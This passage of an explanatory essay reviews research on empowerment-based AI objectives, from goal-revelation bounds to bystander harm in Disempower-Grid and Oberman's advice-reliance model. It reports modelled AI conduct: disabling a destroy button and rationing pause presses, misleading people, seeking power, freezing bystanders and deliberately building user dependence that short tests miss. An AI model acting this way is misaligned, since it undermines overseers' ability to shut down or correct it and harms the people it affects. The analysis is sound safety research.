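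Individual power and empowerment often agree. In the café where a coin decides whose vote on closing time takes effect, the owner has 0.17 bits of individual power if the AI votes at random and 0.32 if it always votes to stay open. The owner's empowerment is 0.19 bits in the first case and 0.32 in the second.

### What behaviour reveals about a goal

Suppose an observer knows that someone wants one of the four rooms, thinks each is equally likely, and watches where they go. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term goal revelation for the number of bits that the observer learns about the person's goal on average. They prove that it lies between a floor set by individual power and a ceiling set by empowerment:

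$$\text{floor} \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{directed information} \;\le\; \text{empowerment}.$$

To see why, suppose each door works 90% of the time and otherwise stays shut. Individual power is $\log_2(4\times 0.9^2)$, or about 1.7 bits.

The floor comes from a simple guessing strategy. The observer assumes that the person wanted whichever room they ended up in. This works well if people usually get what they want, and individual power limits how often it can fail. With $N$ equally likely goals, the guess is right at least $2^I/N$ of the time, which is 81% here. (The true figure is 90%, but squaring each chance makes the bound more cautious.) Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a limit on wrong guesses into a minimum amount of information. If the error rate is at most $e$, the floor is

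$$\log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. For $e=0.19$ and four goals, this gives about 1.0 bit. The observer actually learns 1.8 bits, because they learn everything when the door works and nothing when it doesn't.

Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because a person's goal affects the world only through what the person does. Directed information is the information that the person's actions generate about the path that follows, under their actual behaviour. It resembles effective empowerment, but it covers the whole path and leaves out the world's influence on the person's actions, which would inflate the figure for someone who reacts to what they see. Goal revelation equals directed information when the person always acts the same way for a given goal, but someone who acts partly at random also generates some directed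 information that has nothing to do with their goal.

Empowerment can't be lower than directed information because it is the maximum directed information over all the ways the person could act, including the way they do act. In this example, goal revelation, directed information and empowerment are all 1.8 bits.

Goal revelation can be low even when everyone gets what they want. If a hundred different goals lead people to behave in only two ways, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about someone's goal from their behavior.

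High individual power implies that people reveal their goals and have at least that much empowerment. But people can have high empowerment without being able to reach any goal, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with two examples.

### Twenty useless switches

In a hypothetical example, a person has a control panel with four buttons and 20 switches. Each button delivers a different one of the four things the person might want, while the switches do nothing anybody cares about. An AI decides whether the buttons or the switches work. On each of three turns, the person can use one control or wait.

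If the switches work, the person has 21 options each turn, giving $21^3 = 9{,}261$ possible histories, or 13.2 bits. If the buttons work, the person can get one of the four things on any of the three turns, or get nothing, giving 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI that maximises the person's empowerment therefore turns off the buttons and leaves them with the switches. The person can then reach none of their goals, although the buttons would have let them reach any goal for certain. The version in the paper has only 7 switches, but they still give more empowerment than the buttons, 9 bits compared with 3.7.

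Effective empowerment may handle this case better. A person who only wants one of the four things has no reason to touch the switches, so they generate 0 bits when only the switches work and 2 bits when the buttons do. An assistant like ESR, which learns from what people do, would then keep the buttons on. But this depends on the person ignoring the switches. If the person flips switches at random to pass the time, each flip generates more than 4 bits.

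A designer could also leave the switches out of the description of the world, but that requires knowing in advance which differences matter to people. Empowerment was appealing partly because nobody would have to specify this.

Measuring individual power still requires that decision, which is now made when choosing the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a hand-written list could distort the measure, for instance if some goals come in many more variations than others. As one alternative, they suggest treating every possible state as a goal, but that would make every setting of the switches a goal too. On a single turn, the person could reach 21 goals with the switches (including leaving them unchanged) and 5 with the buttons, so an AI maximising individual power would make the same mistake as before. I don't see how to avoid the problem without some judgement about what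 people might care about, even if that judgement is much rougher than an estimate of what one person wants.

### Crossed wires

Now suppose all four buttons work, but the AI has rewired them so that each delivers the wrong item. A person who doesn't know this presses button 1 for the first item, gets the second, and never gets what they want. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still tell exactly which item the person wanted, so goal revelation stays at 2 bits. Empowerment stays at 3.7 bits because the person can still produce 13 different histories.

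Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a case with two goals and an interface that delivers the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same failure whichever goal the person has. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, and the floor is 0.53 bits if the exponent is 1. When they swap the two goals' results, the person never succeeds and the floor falls to 0, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. No formula based on goal revelation alone can distinguish these interfaces, because swapping the results doesn't change how much information gets through.

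People would soon notice four crossed buttons and adjust, which would restore their individual power. They might not notice if the results came years later. For example, if a pension provider swapped its cautious and risky funds, it would still be following savers' instructions perfectly as measured in bits, and few savers would find out about the swap before the next crash.

### How often the measures disagree

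The researchers built environments specifically to produce both failures. To test less contrived ones, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a simulated person had eight actions, each with five possible outcomes of random probability. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

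The average state had 0.59 bits of empowerment, 0.50 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.27 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 58% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 42%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so this agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. The disagreements were mostly small. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above 96% of states on goal revelation.

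However, these environments had no useless switches, because every outcome was a goal, and no crossed wires, because the person knew what each action did. The simulations therefore suggest that empowerment is a decent stand-in for more goal-based measures when neither problem is present. They don't show how common the problems are in real software. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

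### A floor from records of use

A company can't easily calculate individual power for its customers, because that requires knowing how they would fare with goals they didn't pursue. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor on goal revelation from two averages that a company could compute from its logs. One is $p$, the fraction of sessions in which people got what they were after. The other is the number of possible goals that a session satisfies on average, intended or not. Dividing the second average by the total number of goals gives $q$, the chance that a session would satisfy a goal picked at random. If all goals are equally likely, goal revelation is at least

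$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Take a help desk that handles ten kinds of request, where each session resolves one kind on average, so $q$ is 10%.

| Callers who get what they asked for | Floor on goal revelation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.32 bits |
| 80% | 1.97 bits |
| 50% | 0.74 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 0.15 bits |

A steady fall from 2 bits towards 0 would be a warning that callers' requests had less and less effect on what they received. The value in the last row is positive because what a desk does must still depend on callers' requests if it never does what they ask, so the company also has to check that $p$ is above $q$.

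The formula requires somebody to record what each caller wanted, which may be the hardest part. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system to raise this number, because the system could learn to distort the records.

Unlike the first floor, this one allows goals to overlap. If a canteen puts all ten of its dishes on everyone's tray, everyone gets the dish they wanted, so individual power is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. But diners' choices have no effect on what they get, so empowerment and goal revelation are both 0. The first floor rules this case out by assuming that no path satisfies two goals. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham likewise recommend choosing goals so that each path satisfies exactly one, but the 2026 paper doesn't require this. Without that condition, individual power doesn't distinguish a person who directs an AI from one whom the AI simply serves well.

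### Adding up people and moments

Individual power describes one person at one moment. To turn it into an objective for an AI that affects many people, Heitzig and Potham combine it across people with

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other 1, the total falls to 0.68, so the AI would rather spread power evenly.

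The formula also protects a person's last choice, but the protection weakens as the number of people grows. If two people have 1 bit of power each and $\xi=1$, no gain for one of them can make up for reducing the other to 0. With three people at 1 bit each and the same $\xi$, the AI would take away one person's last choice if the other two rose above 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham prove that protecting each person against the combined gains of $k$ others requires $k \le 2^\xi - 1$, so for eight billion people $\xi$ would have to be about 33. At that setting, a person with a tenth of a bit less power than somebody else would count roughly ten times as much, and the AI would attend almost only to the least powerful.

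The AI then adds up these totals over future moments, giving more weight to periods when people have little power and somewhat less weight to the distant future than to the near future. Another parameter makes the AI averse to uncertainty about how much power people will have. The AI favours actions that score well but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power and don't want an AI to push the measure to extremes.

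In the paper's only reported experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a simulated person behind a locked door. Every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The experiment shows that the objective can produce a helpful plan of several steps, but it involved only one person and gave the robot no opportunity to do harm.

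### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham base most of their claims about the AI's behaviour on small mathematical models or informal reasoning. Many of their predictions are attractive. For example, the AI would make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would also generally follow social norms, because people rely on one another to follow them.

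The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching their goal by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, their discounted chance of reaching the goal is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the loss from the extra delay outweighs the gain from preventing more mistakes.

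The predictions about switching the AI off are less comforting. The AI calculates people's power on the assumption that it will continue to help them, so it counts its own absence as a loss of power. In one model, a person can have a button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it, and the AI can disable either. It usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it rarely enough. If its help raises the person's power from 90 bits to 100, the limit is about one press in every eleven opportunities. This limit falls as the AI becomes more useful, so the systems people depend on most would be the hardest to pause.

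Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might mislead people about one another's intentions if the false beliefs helped those people reach their goals. And it might gain more power than the people it helps. For example, an AI that does research and shares its findings will understand some findings that no person can use.

They reply that it is debatable whether this last effect is a problem if human power also rises. The AI would seek power only where this increased total human power as they measure it. This is the absolute view of control, on which a falling human share does not matter in itself.

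The reply depends on the AI continuing to behave as planned. A person who can reach a hundred goals with an AI's help and two without it scores as highly as one who could reach all hundred alone. If the AI later breaks down or changes its aims, only the first person loses the ability to reach nearly all of those goals. The more power the AI has gained, the harder it will be to correct. Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial remedy in an appendix. The AI could plan as though there were a small chance at every step that it will stop working or start trying to reduce human power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it. They haven't tested this, and the result would depend heavily on the probability the designer chose.

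### When people want fewer options

Another objection, which applies even to an AI that works perfectly, is that people often want to give up options, as they do when they marry, have children or sign a long lease.

The debate about this took place largely on the forum LessWrong, in response to Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more money, knowledge, health and influence. If so, an AI that increases these for people will serve whatever long-term goals they have, without needing a detailed model of their values. Cannell thinks specifying those values could even be dangerous, because the ones that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change, and an AI might lock in a mistaken version.

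Stephen Zhao, who had considered a research project on human empowerment, replied that people sometimes want to commit to a decision even though it reduces their empowerment. His examples include tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree. A real example is the Lunar Lander copilot, which hovered instead of landing when its empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell describes another from an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which a tunnel led to a large reward but left the agent inside it with fewer choices. An assistant that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the other agent from entering. When it looked further ahead, the assistant moved aside.

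That experiment suggests one reply, which is to measure empowerment over a longer period. A tourist inside a submarine has hardly any options for a few hours, but gets them all back afterwards. An assistant that measured empowerment over the next hour would keep the tourist on the dock, but over the next week it would find almost no loss of empowerment. A lander with limited fuel would also have to come down eventually, so a copilot that planned far enough ahead would have a reason to land.

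But Zhao points out that a very long horizon creates the opposite problem. Money gives people options only until they spend it, so an assistant that looked decades ahead would always encourage them to save. Cannell accepts that long horizons favour saving, and suggests either matching the AI's discount rate to people's own or using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The second suggestion is sensible, but in making it Cannell concedes much of the objection, because an AI would still need to know what people value.

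It also doesn't help with lasting commitments. Parents give up some of their time, money and freedom to move for twenty years or more, and they don't usually have children to gain options later. Cannell acknowledges that an AI devoted to empowering a few specific people "may seek to end reproduction". Most parents would think such an AI was badly mistaken about why they value their freedom, though Cannell expects the problem to matter less for an AI that empowers humanity in general.

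Another commenter asked how empowerment would distinguish an AI that spends Monday earning money for someone from one that spends Monday brainwashing them to want more power. Either could leave the person with more influence from Tuesday onwards. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI would find it more effective to make the money itself. That may be true, but it only concerns which method works better, so it gives the AI no reason to avoid brainwashing when brainwashing works. Individual power is only slightly better. It counts every possible goal, whichever one the person has, so an AI gains nothing by changing what they want, but it loses nothing either.

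Individual power does handle commitment better in one respect. Having a child is itself a possible goal, so an AI that always prevented it would lower the prospective parents' power. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect their AI to obey an irreversible command eventually, though it might delay to keep the decision open. In their model of confirmation, the delay is short. The AI would ask just three times, even if the person lost only one part in ten thousand with each step of waiting. But the model assumes the AI considers only the person's power at the moment it sets the rule. An AI that also valued their options in later years would have more reason to stall, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

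Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course for future work, in which the AI starts with no assumptions about people's goals and gradually gives more weight to the ones they seem to have. Such an assistant could stop protecting a couple's other options once it was clear that they wanted a child. But it would also face the difficulties of reward inference, and a wrong guess would again lead it to close off options that people wanted.

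## When helping one person takes control from another

The assistants described so far each had one person to help. In a home or hospital, an assistant would also affect relatives, carers and other patients. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, studied the effects on these bystanders, people whom an assistant affects but isn't trained to help. They started from caregiving, where the aim is often to increase someone's general autonomy rather than to help with a particular task. They showed that an assistant that maximises one person's empowerment can unintentionally reduce another's.

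### A box in a corridor

Suppose a corridor is one square wide and seven squares long. The user stands at the left end and the bystander at the right end, with a box between them that neither can move. An assistant can slide the box along the corridor and then leave it. If we allow enough time to walk the whole corridor, each person's empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of squares they can reach.

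| Position of the box | User | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 2 (at the start) | 0 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Square 3 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Square 4 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Square 5 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Square 6 | 2.32 bits | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |

An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment pushes the box to square 6, which frees the user and shuts in the bystander. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes agents trained to maximise the number of states that another agent can reach. That objective would give the same result, because the user can reach the most squares when the box is on square 6.

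Space is scarce in this corridor, so whatever the user gains, the bystander loses. But an assistant can also harm the bystander when it could help the user without doing so. Suppose it can put the box either in an empty closet or in the doorway of a room where the bystander is sitting, and the user never goes into either. Both choices clear the user's way, so the assistant picks whichever is quicker, even if that traps the bystander in the room.

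### What the assistants learned

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated environments, to test whether an assistant that helps one person takes control from another. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal, regardless of what the other earns. The assistant can't see either goal.

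The study compared four kinds of assistant. One maximised the user's empowerment, one inferred the user's goal from their movements and helped them reach it, and one maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The fourth acted at random and was the "no assistance" baseline. A bystander counted as disempowered if they had less empowerment with a trained assistant than with the random one.

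To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tries each of their possible actions $a$ and simulates many short futures. The person takes action $a$ first, and then everyone moves at random for two more steps. If $P_a(s)$ is the fraction of these futures in which the person ends up on square $s$, and $P(s)$ is its average over all the actions, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a}\sum_{s} P_a(s)\log\frac{P_a(s)}{P(s)},$$

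where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. This is the mutual information between the person's first move and their position three steps later, if they choose the first move evenly. It is much lower than their empowerment over three steps, because the random moves that follow blur the effect of the first. On an open grid where a person can stay put or move in four directions, the estimate is about 0.71 bits, compared with 4.64 bits for someone who chooses all three moves. It still drops to zero for a person who is completely boxed in.

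The largest experiment used 400 generated layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander. The margins of error are mostly about five percentage points.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
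| Move any box without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The harm took a different form in each condition. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, though it didn't learn this in every training run. An assistant without a body left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander learned to do so when the bystander tried to move near the user.

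Freezing the bystander was a much bigger problem with goal inference than with maximising empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements interfere with the user's progress towards the inferred goal, and freezing the bystander prevents this. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment has less to gain from freezing the bystander, because its estimate of empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. Overall, goal inference was no safer for bystanders than maximising empowerment, and was sometimes far worse.

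The two assistants often behaved differently in identical surroundings, which fits a theorem in the same work. Let $H(s)$ be the assistant's actions in state $s$ that raise the user's future empowerment by at least a set amount and lower the bystander's by at least another. The theorem concerns how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the benchmark does:

$$\eta = \sum_s d(s)\,\big[\pi_A(H(s)\mid s) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(H(s)\mid s)\big]_+.$$

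Here $d(s)$ is how often the trained assistant visits state $s$, with later visits counting less. The policies of the trained assistant and the benchmark are $\pi_A$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. For example, if one of five actions is harmful in this way, the random assistant takes it 20% of the time. A trained assistant that always takes it adds 0.8 to $\eta$ on the first step it does so. The theorem shows that opportunities for harm lead to disempowerment only when the assistant takes such actions systematically.

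### How much the percentages mean

The random benchmark affects what counts as harm. A random assistant that can move any box will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident. An assistant that never touches that box therefore disempowers the bystander by this definition, even though it doesn't change their situation. It would not count as disempowering them if the benchmark were an assistant that does nothing. The random benchmark may also partly explain the low figure of 27%, since a random assistant that can freeze people presumably does so now and then, which makes the benchmark easier to beat.

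A different weakness of the empowerment estimate is that it assumes everyone else, including the assistant, acts at random. If an assistant always freezes the bystander as soon as they step towards the door, the bystander can't leave, but the estimate is as high as it would be if the assistant froze them only occasionally. Human empowerment as defined earlier would be lower because it uses the assistant's real policy. With a three-step horizon, the estimate also misses obstacles more than three steps away.

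The layouts aren't typical rooms either. The generator looks for a starting square where the user has few ways out and then puts boxes around it, so the user needs help from the outset. An earlier test used 110 layouts that differed in the positions of the goals and of the keys needed to enter them. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them, or 96%. That rate is much higher than the one for assistants that maximised the user's empowerment in the 400 later layouts, which suggests that the earlier design contained bottlenecks that made harm likely. These experiments show that harm to bystanders doesn't depend on one contrived map, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would happen in a real home.

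The simulated bystanders also follow fixed policies. A real person would complain, walk around the assistant or unplug it.

### Adding the two people's empowerment

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. In the corridor, an assistant that maximises the sum of the two people's empowerment moves the box to the middle, which gives each person 1.58 bits. In the closet example, it puts the box in the closet, and the user loses nothing except perhaps a few seconds.

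Yang and colleagues tested this on the 106 layouts where the first assistant had harmed the bystander. With summed empowerment as its objective, the assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no statistically significant effect in the rest. Another version of the paper swaps these figures, with an increase in 51 layouts and none in 55, so we can only say that about half improved. In those layouts, the bystander finished with only about 2% more empowerment than with a random assistant. The new objective therefore mostly prevented harm and did little to empower the bystander.

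With an assistant that considered both people, the user earned significantly less reward than with one devoted to them alone, while the bystander earned significantly more. If the single-user assistant had only been careless, as with the closet, the user should have lost little. The drop suggests that many layouts were more like the corridor, where the two people needed the same space, though an assistant that considers two people may also have been harder to train.

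The researchers call this sum "joint empowerment" and credit it to van der Heiden and colleagues, whose paper defines it instead as the channel capacity of everyone's actions taken together. The sum can be higher or lower than that capacity. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end, and flipping either switch changes the light. If each person can count on the other to leave their switch alone, each has 1 bit of empowerment and the sum is 2 bits. If both flip their switches at random, each has 0 bits and the sum is 0. The channel capacity of their joint actions is 1 bit in both cases, because the light can only be on or off.

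If we include the assistant's actions in joint empowerment and look far enough ahead, the three agents in the corridor can produce 35 arrangements of two people and a box. Joint empowerment is then $\log_2 35$, or 5.13 bits, wherever the box is now, because the assistant could always move it later. Training an assistant to increase that figure would therefore not reward it for letting anyone out.

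A plain sum still lets an assistant take a bystander's last bit of empowerment if the user gains more than 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham propose an inequality-averse total that makes such trades harder. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. They also point out that the assistant needs to know what each bystander can do, which may be feasible for one relative at home but is less so for everyone who walks through a hospital ward.

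### Other people as interference

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* offers a way to calculate empowerment in larger groups. Its model comes from radio engineering, where several transmitters share the air and each receiver picks up the others' signals as interference. Each agent "transmits" its actions to its own future state, and everybody else's actions add noise. In the simplest case, where each agent controls a single quantity such as an angle, agent $n$ has

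$$\mathcal{E}_n = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{V_n}{N+\sum_{m\neq n} V_{m\to n}}\right) \text{ bits.}$$

$V_n$ is the variance agent $n$ can produce in its own future state, $N$ is the variance of the noise in its sensor, and $V_{m\to n}$ is the variance that agent $m$ adds. If $V_n=3$ and $N=1$, an agent on its own has 1 bit of empowerment. If a neighbour adds a variance of 2, this falls to 0.5 bits.

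When agents control several quantities, each must also decide how to divide its effort among them. The program adjusts one agent at a time, treating the others as fixed, until no agent can gain by changing alone. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that actions have small, roughly linear effects. It also treats the other agents as if they were trying a range of actions, regardless of what they will actually do. A neighbour who always steps aside therefore still counts as noise, much as the assistant does in Disempower-Grid.

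The researchers applied the model to a standard simulation of flocking, in which agents move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. They let each agent add some steering of its own and measured its control over its heading. Without the extra steering, 125 agents soon all faced the same way, and their average empowerment fell steadily as they aligned. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

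In another run with 100 agents, one "leader" maximised its own empowerment and the other 99 maximised the leader's. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the flock, while the others lined up with one another. In the ordinary flock, such alignment went with low empowerment, so the followers probably lost control over their headings.

In the corridor, the assistant takes control from a bystander its objective leaves out, whereas the followers in the flock give up control because of their own objective. Organisations can resemble the flock. A manager can call a meeting at an hour's notice if everyone else keeps their calendar clear. An AI scheduler that protected the manager's options would have a reason to keep those calendars clear, and it would look very successful if we measured only the manager's control.

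### One AI and several people

A single combined figure for "the humans" in a team can hide this. The two people in the corridor have a total of 2.32 bits whether the box is on square 2 or square 6, but a different person is shut in each time. To find out whether an AI has taken control from somebody, we need a separate figure for each person, including those who never asked for its help.

Giving everyone their own assistant wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Belikov notes that a group doesn't automatically maximise its joint empowerment when each member maximises their own, and suggests, by analogy with biology, that members may compete or dominate one another. In the corridor, two assistants would push the box from opposite sides. *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that empowering users can bring their interests into conflict, and leaves open how to resolve this.

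Bystanders don't always lose, however. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) used language models to simulate a car rental market in which half the customers had an assistant that could cancel an unwanted add-on. Across 30 simulated markets, customers without an assistant paid an estimated $0.38 more per rental day, with a range of uncertainty that included zero. A forecast based on simple rules had put the increase at $3.60, and economic theory also predicts that sellers will raise the basic price to make up for the lost fees. Sellers did raise it, but they also cut the fees for all customers. The study measured spending, not control, and its customers were simulated, but it shows that the effect on bystanders can depend on how third parties respond, which Disempower-Grid leaves out.

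Evidence about current assistants mostly concerns other kinds of harm. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that came to involve other people. It identifies 118 separate cases of risk, including leaks of private information and confusion about who was speaking. Some directly affect control. For example, a voice assistant can mistake a bystander's words for the user's and change the user's request, so the bystander takes control from the user.

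*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one approach, in which each user has a level of authority and a priority weight set from outside. The AI may not satisfy a junior user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior one. This can work in an office with a clear hierarchy, but it doesn't protect bystanders, because they make no requests and have no weight.

Another option is to set a floor for each person, so that the assistant could never leave anyone with less empowerment than they would have had without it. In the closet example, this would protect the bystander with almost no downside. In the corridor, though, the assistant couldn't move the box at all, and the user would stay trapped with 0 bits. Moving the box one square would give the user 1 bit and take about a third of a bit from the bystander. Most people would probably accept that trade, but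 doing so requires a judgement about fairness, which empowerment doesn't measure.

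## When the AI acts only by giving advice

An AI can influence people through advice alone. Suppose the AI in the hall with four doors can't lock the doors or turn the carousel. It can only tell the person which door to try, and the person always follows its advice. Each door still leads to its own room, so human empowerment is 2 bits. Joint empowerment is also 2 bits, because the advice affects the world only through the door the person opens. The human share is therefore 100%, even though the AI picks every room.

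Effective empowerment has the same gap. If the AI names each door equally often, the person's actions carry 2 bits of information about where they end up, the same as if the person had picked the doors without advice. All of these figures are calculated from the person's actions, without accounting for the reasons behind them. The AI's own empowerment is also 2 bits, which at least shows that its advice affects where the person ends up.

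We can close the gap by treating the person's habit of following advice as part of the channel. The input is the door they would have taken without advice. Suppose they follow the advice half the time, and the AI recommends doors at random. They reach the room they had in mind 62.5% of the time, because the advice sometimes matches their intention. Their intention carries only 0.45 bits of information about the room they reach, and 0 bits if they always follow the advice.

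Adam Oberman of McGill University takes a similar approach in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, but measures what people can get instead of counting bits.

### Reliance that grows with use

Some AI safety researchers have proposed "boxing" an AI, which means letting it answer questions but not act. They reason that people can always ignore the answers. Oberman replies that people can ignore any single answer but may lose that ability over a long relationship. For example, a driver asks an assistant for directions and finds that it is usually right, so they stop checking. A year later their goals are the same, but they follow every turn and couldn't find the route alone.

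In the model, reliance is the fraction $\varepsilon$ of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. In each round, the person does what the AI's message directs with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

The growth rate $\eta$ depends on the message and is high for messages that flatter the person or encourage dependence. It applies only to the part of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. The decay rate $\delta$ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round.

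Suppose a person starts with no reliance, the growth rate $\eta$ is 0.1 and the decay rate $\delta$ is 0.05. Reliance is 0.10 after one round, $0.95\times0.10+0.1\times0.90=0.185$ after two, and about 0.257 after three. It levels off at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$, or two thirds, where growth and decay cancel out.

With these numbers, reliance rises faster than it falls. It passes one third in the fifth round. If the AI keeps encouraging reliance until it nears two thirds and then stops, reliance takes about 14 rounds to fall back to one third.

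### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can secure whatever the AI says:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi_H}\,\min_{\sigma}\,V_u(x,\varepsilon;\pi_H,\sigma).$$

Here $u$ is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the person wants it, and $x$ is their situation. $V_u$ is the total value they can expect, with later rounds counting less. The person picks the best policy $\pi_H$ for the times when they don't follow the advice, and we assume the AI picks its messages by the rule $\sigma$ that is worst for them. Reliance stays fixed during this calculation. A person's power is the collection of these values, one for each utility function they might have.

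For example, suppose someone in the hall wants to reach room 3 and follows the AI's advice 40% of the time. An unhelpful AI would never name door 3, so the person can guarantee at most a 60% chance of reaching the room on one try.

The guarantee stays at 60% even if the AI always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The person then gets everything they want, but they couldn't resist if the AI changed its behaviour. Oberman connects this to the republican idea of freedom, which treats even unused power over someone as domination. He counts the benefit of such advice separately, as an offset to the loss.

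Oberman prefers this measure to empowerment because he wants to calculate how much a person has lost by their own standards, and empowerment doesn't depend on what people want.

His main result about human power is that it can't rise as reliance grows. If $\varepsilon'$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, then

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon') \le W_u(x,\varepsilon)$$

for every utility function $u$. The proof uses imitation. An AI with more influence can do anything a less influential one could, by spending its extra influence on telling the person to do what they already intended. The worst it can do is therefore at least as bad as before.

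This requires what Oberman calls Echo, the assumption that the AI can recommend anything the person could do alone, with the same results. Without Echo, the guarantee can rise. Suppose a driver in an unfamiliar town has a 50% chance of arriving on time without help, and a navigation device can only display a route that gives them a 90% chance. The more the driver relies on the device, the better their guarantee. Oberman considers Echo realistic for language models, which can produce any text up to some length. That seems right, and it suggests that relying on a narrow tool can be safer than relying on a general one.

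### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

To find out when an AI would deliberately build reliance, Oberman considers an adviser that maximises approval. In his example, a person chooses each round between a hard task they value and an easy one they don't. The adviser pushes them towards the easy one, so the fraction of their behaviour that follows the advice equals the fraction of value they can no longer guarantee.

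The adviser can either give its most helpful answer, which leaves reliance unchanged, or send a message that builds dependence. That message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units but closes 1% of the gap between current reliance and full reliance. People who rely on the adviser also rate it more highly, so each extra percentage point of reliance raises approval by 0.01 units in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before, and reliance doesn't decay during a session.

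In a session of 15 rounds, a dependence-building message in the first round can produce gains in the 14 later rounds. With discounting, these gains total about 0.097 units, slightly less than the initial loss from sending the message. In a session of 16 rounds, they total about 0.102, slightly more than the loss. The best policy therefore changes between 15 and 16 rounds.

The change is tiny at first. The table applies Oberman's formulas to longer relationships as well.

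| Length of relationship | Dependence-building messages | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 12 | 11% |
| No end | 64 | 47% |

A more patient adviser, one that valued each round only 1% less than the one before, would keep building reliance in an endless relationship until reliance reached about 90%. The same AI could therefore look harmless in short tests and behave differently with people who use it for years.

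### Limits on influence and memory

A safety check at launch does little in this model. It might confirm that people don't yet rely on the AI, but that stops being true as reliance grows. Checking that no single message can change people's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows adds nothing, because every message meets that condition automatically.

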